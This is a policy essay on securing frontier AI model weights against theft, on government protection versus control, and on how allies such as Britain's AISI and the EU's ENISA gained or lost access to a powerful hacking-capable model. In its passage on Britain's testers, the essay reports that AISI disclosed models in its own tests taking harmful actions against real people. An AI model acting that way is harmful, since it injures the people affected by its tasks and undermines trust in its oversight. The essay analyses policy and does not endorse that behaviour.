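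*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Mythos, puts the frontier companies at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by Far.ai, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of level 4. Both are outside estimates, since companies don't publish a rating. They are consistent with a version of Anthropic's safety policy that promised protection against criminals, corporate spies and employees, but covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. A state that badly wants the weights of a hacking model would probably target the company directly.

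Level 5 covers physical security, insiders and supply chains as well as computers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A company would have to check that nobody had tampered with its chips on the way from the factory, and arrange its work so that no single employee could copy the weights.

The operator could also limit how fast data can leave the building. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the only link out carries 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who took over the whole link would need about 116 days to copy them. The same link could send answers to roughly 500 people at 50 tokens a second each. This would suit a restricted model with a few hundred users, but not a product with millions of customers. The most secure arrangement therefore conflicts with wide access, whether a company or a government runs the servers.

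The secure data centres and protected supply chains needed for level 5 also take years to build, as War on the Rocks (2025) points out, while models improve within months. Companies already have strong reasons to keep their models from China, as opponents of regulation argue. But as with a careless release, the company would bear only part of the harm from a theft, so it has too little reason to pay for level 5.

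A government takeover wouldn't shorten the construction time much. The NSA is reportedly short of new chips, so officials who seized a model tomorrow might have to leave it in the company's data centre.

### Protection without control

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their essay appeared in Just Security on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. The government could accept that responsibility without holding the model weights, and most of the detailed proposals for government help would leave the weights with the companies.

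Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer AI developers and their data centres the voluntary threat detection it already gives other industries. They also propose funding research into tamper-resistant hardware and running a small trial of highly secure hosting to find out what it costs. The think tank IFP recommends security guidelines for model weights, tested first in a government facility. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the top security level. The government can also act against thieves. Just Security reports that a House committee advanced a bill in April that would authorise sanctions on foreign groups that extract American models' abilities.

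This help could still turn into control. To detect intruders, the NSA would need to see some of what happens on a company's network, and it has said it wants access to "all" models. If level 5 required security clearances, officials would decide who could work at the company and could exclude its foreign researchers, as the June export directive briefly did for two models. A company that relied on a government building would also find it hard to refuse the government's requests.

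Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Private companies own American reactors and employ the guards, while a federal regulator specifies the kind of attack the guards must be able to resist and tests them with mock attacks. For AI, regulators could similarly set the security level a model needs and let the company decide how to meet it. Independent auditors could do much of the checking. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who get access like an employee's, and Amodei wants a law requiring such evaluators across the industry. However, each evaluator is another insider to vet.

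The nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor that fails to meet its standards, and a security standard for AI would be weak without a similar power. So the government can probably protect the models without owning or holding them, but it would need more oversight than it has now. To keep that oversight from becoming control over the models' release or use, Congress could bar the officials who protect a company from sharing what they learn with those who approve its models or hack foreign networks. The government could start issuing voluntary threat warnings immediately, without any new power.

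### One copy or several

Each additional holder of a model gives thieves another target. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its copy in a year, and the chances are independent. With five holders, the chance that at least one loses a copy is 23 percent, and each would have to cut its own risk to about 1 percent to bring the total back down to 5 percent. One careless holder can keep the total high even if the others are careful. If four have a 1 percent risk and the fifth has a 20 percent risk, the total is again 23 percent.

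This counts against giving separate copies to the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon while the developer keeps its own, because the government would add places to steal from without removing any. Companies also add such places when they sell access to their models through other firms' clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably couldn't stop corporate spies at the companies that host its weights from stealing them. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy didn't cover that threat, but even if that is right, the weights would be no safer.

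If there is only one copy of the model, every defender loses it at once if the site fails or the official in charge withdraws it. A backup at a second secure site would protect against fires and power cuts, but not against a bad decision by the official. Rival companies' models protect better against that, because a hospital that loses access to one can switch to another. But a thief who wants a hacking model can then target whichever company has the weakest security.

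Even perfect security for the weights wouldn't protect the methods used to produce them. RAND notes that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, which makes them much harder to centralise than the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A spy who stole the methods could help a rival build its own model without taking the weights.

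A single, heavily guarded site makes the most sense for a new model in its first months, when few people need to use it and no comparable open-weight model exists. Once anyone can download an equivalent, a thief gains little by stealing the old weights, and the developer can move its strictest protection to the next model. An agency that needs to run the newest model on classified data could have a second copy, provided it met the same security standard as the developer and an outsider verified this.

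## Allies and rivals of the country that holds the models

A French power company that wants to use Mythos 5 needs permission from Anthropic, and perhaps from the US government too. Americans who argue about who should control these models are partly arguing about which institution is accountable to them, but neither is accountable to the French. Every country without a frontier laboratory depends on a foreign institution for access, whether the company or the state controls the models.

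Companies and the US government have different interests in deciding who gets access. A company wants foreign customers and has to obey the laws of the countries where it sells. The US government has alliances to maintain, but its voters are American, so it has good reason to get American systems repaired first. In 2026, the companies were usually more willing than the government to give foreigners access. Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries ten days before the Commerce Department's June directive shut foreigners out.

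### Britain's testers

AISI, the British government's testing institute, was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Since AISI was founded in 2023, leading companies had let it examine their models before release. This gave British officials an early look at what attackers might soon be able to do. The British and American institutes had also agreed to run joint tests and share access to models, according to *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, which AISI published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

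AISI can't compel the companies to share a model, so it depends on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the company had left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its tests before release. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every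 new frontier model", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report that Anthropic had not left AISI out before, unless the policy was new or Anthropic had not been following it.

The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But Kelly's article appeared on 9 September, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) went without Mythos 5.1 for at least a month. If open-weight models are four months behind, the low end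 of AISI's July estimate, a month's delay uses up a quarter of the time British defenders have to prepare.

Washington could have made a better argument than the official's. Every extra holder or tester of a new model adds some risk, and AISI had disclosed in August that models in its own tests had taken harmful actions against real people. The official didn't mention this in the remarks Politico published.

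AISI doesn't need the US government's permission to test Chinese models with public weights, and it reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. But it also needed results from Mythos 5 to compare that model with the best American ones.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups had called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but it declined, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own new model and began contacting member states.

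Anthropic agreed around the end of May to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU body with access (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides then had to agree on terms. A source told Agence Europe that the talks were about how to guarantee secure access on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). They also covered how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA had reason to be careful about this, because searching an EU network for flaws could give the model's American host a list of ways to break in.

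Techzine reports that the June shutdown then interrupted the talks, and that Mythos 5 afterwards stayed with approved American organisations. The 18-day shutdown accounts for only a small part of the three months between the agreement in principle and the start of testing. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining time was spent negotiating terms and how much waiting for the US government.

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and doesn't have version 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards apply to the service ENISA uses. OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September, and ENISA was testing it about a week later.

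Unlike AISI, the EU has a law it can use. On 2 August, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. ENISA had Mythos 5 within six weeks. The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure made any difference, and Anthropic had offered access two months before the obligations became enforceable. The Act is less effective against a model that a company keeps off the European market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, because the EU can penalise a company for what it sells in Europe but can't easily make it sell there, let alone overrule the White House.

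The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for structured access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could settle some of the security questions before the next negotiation.

### Sharing a model before release

At the G7 summit in June, days after the shutdown, leaders discussed how trusted allies could get advanced American models, particularly to protect critical infrastructure (Teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls*). Matthew Ferren wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly warned the other leaders that the export ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

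After the White House finished its framework in August, it was publicly unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An ally that was a trusted partner might wait a month for a new model because of the 30-day government review, and other allies would wait longer. In mid-October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

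If the Telegraph's report is right, a company can now share an unreleased model with AISI without angering the White House. It is not publicly known whether the same is true for testers in Germany or Japan. The September restriction was a request rather than a published rule, so officials could bring it back informally.

### Buying, sharing or building

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey analyse the position of countries that depend on foreign models. They call the United States and China "producer states". The two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from them.

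A producer state wants to restrict a model that can find flaws and write exploits, but its allies' defenders need the model for those same abilities. If the state restricts access, attackers may still use open-weight models or get into hosted ones with false accounts, while a hospital in an allied country loses its best tool. The ally also learns not to rely on the producer. After the June shutdown, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

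Woodward and Rogoyski compare relying on another country's AI models to relying on its satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies might want their own AI models for the same reason. But a national model could fall far behind within a year, while a navigation system stays useful for decades.

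To avoid such a scramble, Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to publish their criteria for restricting models. They also want the laboratories to set up schemes that keep access open for allied cyber agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, even when everyone else loses it. Such a scheme could have let a French power company continue checking its control software with Mythos 5 in June.

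The proposal would reduce the harm from a sudden shutdown, but the producer would still decide who counts as an ally. Britain lost early access for a month, even though its relationship with the American laboratories was about as good as any foreign government could hope for. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to negotiate standing guarantees like those they negotiate for energy and defence supplies. The guarantees would include advance consultation and remedies if the producer breaks them.

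A country that trained its own frontier model would not need such guarantees, but few could afford to. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, relies on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

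| Approach | What the country gets | Known costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy hosted access | The newest models, if the supplier agrees | $25 per million tokens in and $125 out for Mythos Preview | The company or its government can end it |
| Pool resources with allies | Shared data centres and possibly shared models | €200 billion target for the EU's InvestAI programme | Imported chips, and partners who must agree |
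| Host an open-weight model | A model that nobody can withdraw | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Some months behind, and often Chinese |
| Train a frontier model | Freedom from foreign developers | Over $1 billion a training run by 2027, plus the data centre | Costs that multiply every year |

Hosting is the cheapest way for a country to hold a strong model itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At the cluster prices above, $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, a set of 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A country would need many sets, secure buildings and staff to run them, so Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for national hosting is much higher.

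They also point out that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best. But a model that good is probably already free to download. A country that trains its own would mostly be paying for confidence in where the model came from, and for insurance in case Chinese companies stop publishing theirs.

The sensible course for most countries is to buy access to the newest models from more than one supplier and keep an open-weight model on domestic machines for emergencies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something close to this, and their case has grown stronger since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking networks. They also think a country short of money would almost certainly be better protected by spending it on patching and monitoring than on training a model.

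### China's rules on reporting flaws

A user whose emergency model is Chinese has reason to ask what control Beijing has over the developer. The Chinese state's claim on software flaws is better documented than the rest of that control.

Since September 2021, companies that provide network hardware or software in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Companies can't wait until they have a patch, so the ministry can learn of a flaw while every user is still exposed. The rules also encourage researchers to report flaws to the ministry, and forbid them to give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The United States has no general equivalent, since reporting to its Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary for companies.

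The Chinese ministry has shown that it expects companies to cooperate. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used across much of the internet, and reported it to the software's maintainers. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre for computer security. That centre shares flaws with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency.

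There is good public evidence for China's reporting duty and for the route by which reports can reach its spies. The claim that the spies then use the reports for attacks is an inference, though a reasonable one. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that this "likely" reflected the new rules. It based this judgement largely on timing and didn't connect a particular attack with a particular report.

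Models like Mythos could make the rules much more valuable to Beijing. Suppose Mythos finds a serious flaw in a router that an American company also sells in China. Once the company learns of the flaw, its Chinese business may have to tell the ministry within two days, long before most owners have installed a patch. Project Glasswing could then be giving Chinese officials early notice of some of the flaws it is meant to fix, though how often this happens is unknown.

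The 2021 rules don't mention AI models. A Chinese laboratory whose model finds flaws in someone else's software would probably come under the provisions for researchers, which encourage reporting to the state but don't clearly require it. However, a separate 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so a laboratory could hardly refuse if the Ministry of State Security asked for its findings.

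### How Beijing steers its laboratories

China's leading AI laboratories are mostly private or partly private companies. The Cairo Review describes the government's approach to them as "state steering". Officials can require a company to register its models, review its security, influence which laboratories get computing power, and give informal guidance that companies have good reason to follow. With these powers, they have little need to take over a laboratory. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make the laboratory valuable, and Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms.

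China's legal tools and policy documents are public, but the claim that Beijing will keep steering the laboratories instead of seizing them is a forecast by The Cairo Review. How much Chinese security services already use the laboratories' best models is mostly guesswork. More is known about the NSA's use because its staff and suppliers talk to reporters. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts. A Chinese laboratory that tried this with the People's Liberation Army would have very little chance of success.

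The Chinese government has so far let companies publish strong hacking models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It presumably tolerates these releases, since it could have stopped them. It is less clear whether it has a settled policy of encouraging them, or whether officials saw the models before their release.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might restrict future models if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They therefore advise governments to store copies of current Chinese models' weights on their own machines now. They see a similar danger from Washington, which in July was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt the same limits, they could lose both the American model and the Chinese fallback because of decisions made in Washington.

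### Whether American restrictions help Chinese models

Critics of the June shutdown often say it pushed customers towards China. The Stimson Center argues that countries may turn to Chinese AI if the United States can withhold its models at will. It adds that countries in the global majority, roughly the world outside the rich West, are widely adopting China's open models, but gives no figures. Ferren similarly argues that allies won't adopt a model that Washington might restrict without warning.

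The reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The best figure comes from a July letter by the Little Tech Association, which represents startups and was lobbying against limits on open models. In a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their work on open-weight models. The founders mostly used American hosts or their own hardware. The survey shows that open models were popular, but not that the shutdown made them so. Open models are also cheaper and easier to adapt, and a customer who lost Fable 5 in June could have switched to OpenAI or Google instead.

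Testing the claim would require comparing how many customers moved to Chinese models before and after 12 June, and checking whether foreign customers moved faster than American ones. Until that is done, it is safer to conclude that the shutdown gave foreign governments a strong reason to keep a fallback, and that the best one they can download is often Chinese. A ministry that keeps Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers for emergencies may still pay Anthropic for everyday work.

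A customer who uses a Chinese model through a service in Beijing is subject to Chinese control over access instead of American control. Running downloaded weights avoids both, although the model may still have flaws or biases from its training.

### Agreements between states

Before Mythos existed, Haydn Belfield proposed much more ambitious arrangements in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Allies would then have a say in how the models were built and who got them, instead of asking for access afterwards.

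The joint project would help countries such as Britain and France the most, but the United States would have to give up some control over its most valuable technology. The September dispute over AISI suggests that this administration would be reluctant. The chip rule works only if countries can't get chips elsewhere, and Ferren says Chinese firms already obtain American-designed ones through poorly guarded loopholes. Even a strict rule wouldn't take back the hacking models that anyone can already download.

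An agreement that included China would have to start smaller. According to The Cairo Review, a US-Chinese dialogue on frontier models was up for discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in May, mainly because of Mythos. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also suggested a body like the nuclear agency that might include China. The Cairo Review says such a forum could discuss when to release models, how to test them and how to communicate in a crisis, before security officials on either side decide that only state control is safe.

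A promise to report flaws instead of hoarding them would be almost impossible to check, since neither the NSA nor the Ministry of State Security will open its files. A delay before publishing weights would be much easier to check because anyone can see when weights are published. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. British and American testers published a joint assessment on 23 July. If companies in both countries agreed to wait two or three months between selling a hacking model and publishing its weights, testers could warn software makers and defenders could use the hosted version to find flaws. Chinese companies would lose some of the speed that makes their models popular, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as fewer limits on chips.

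Britain will have a chance to raise such ideas in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group that includes the United States and China. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to seek common international safety standards. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, though in October his new task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.
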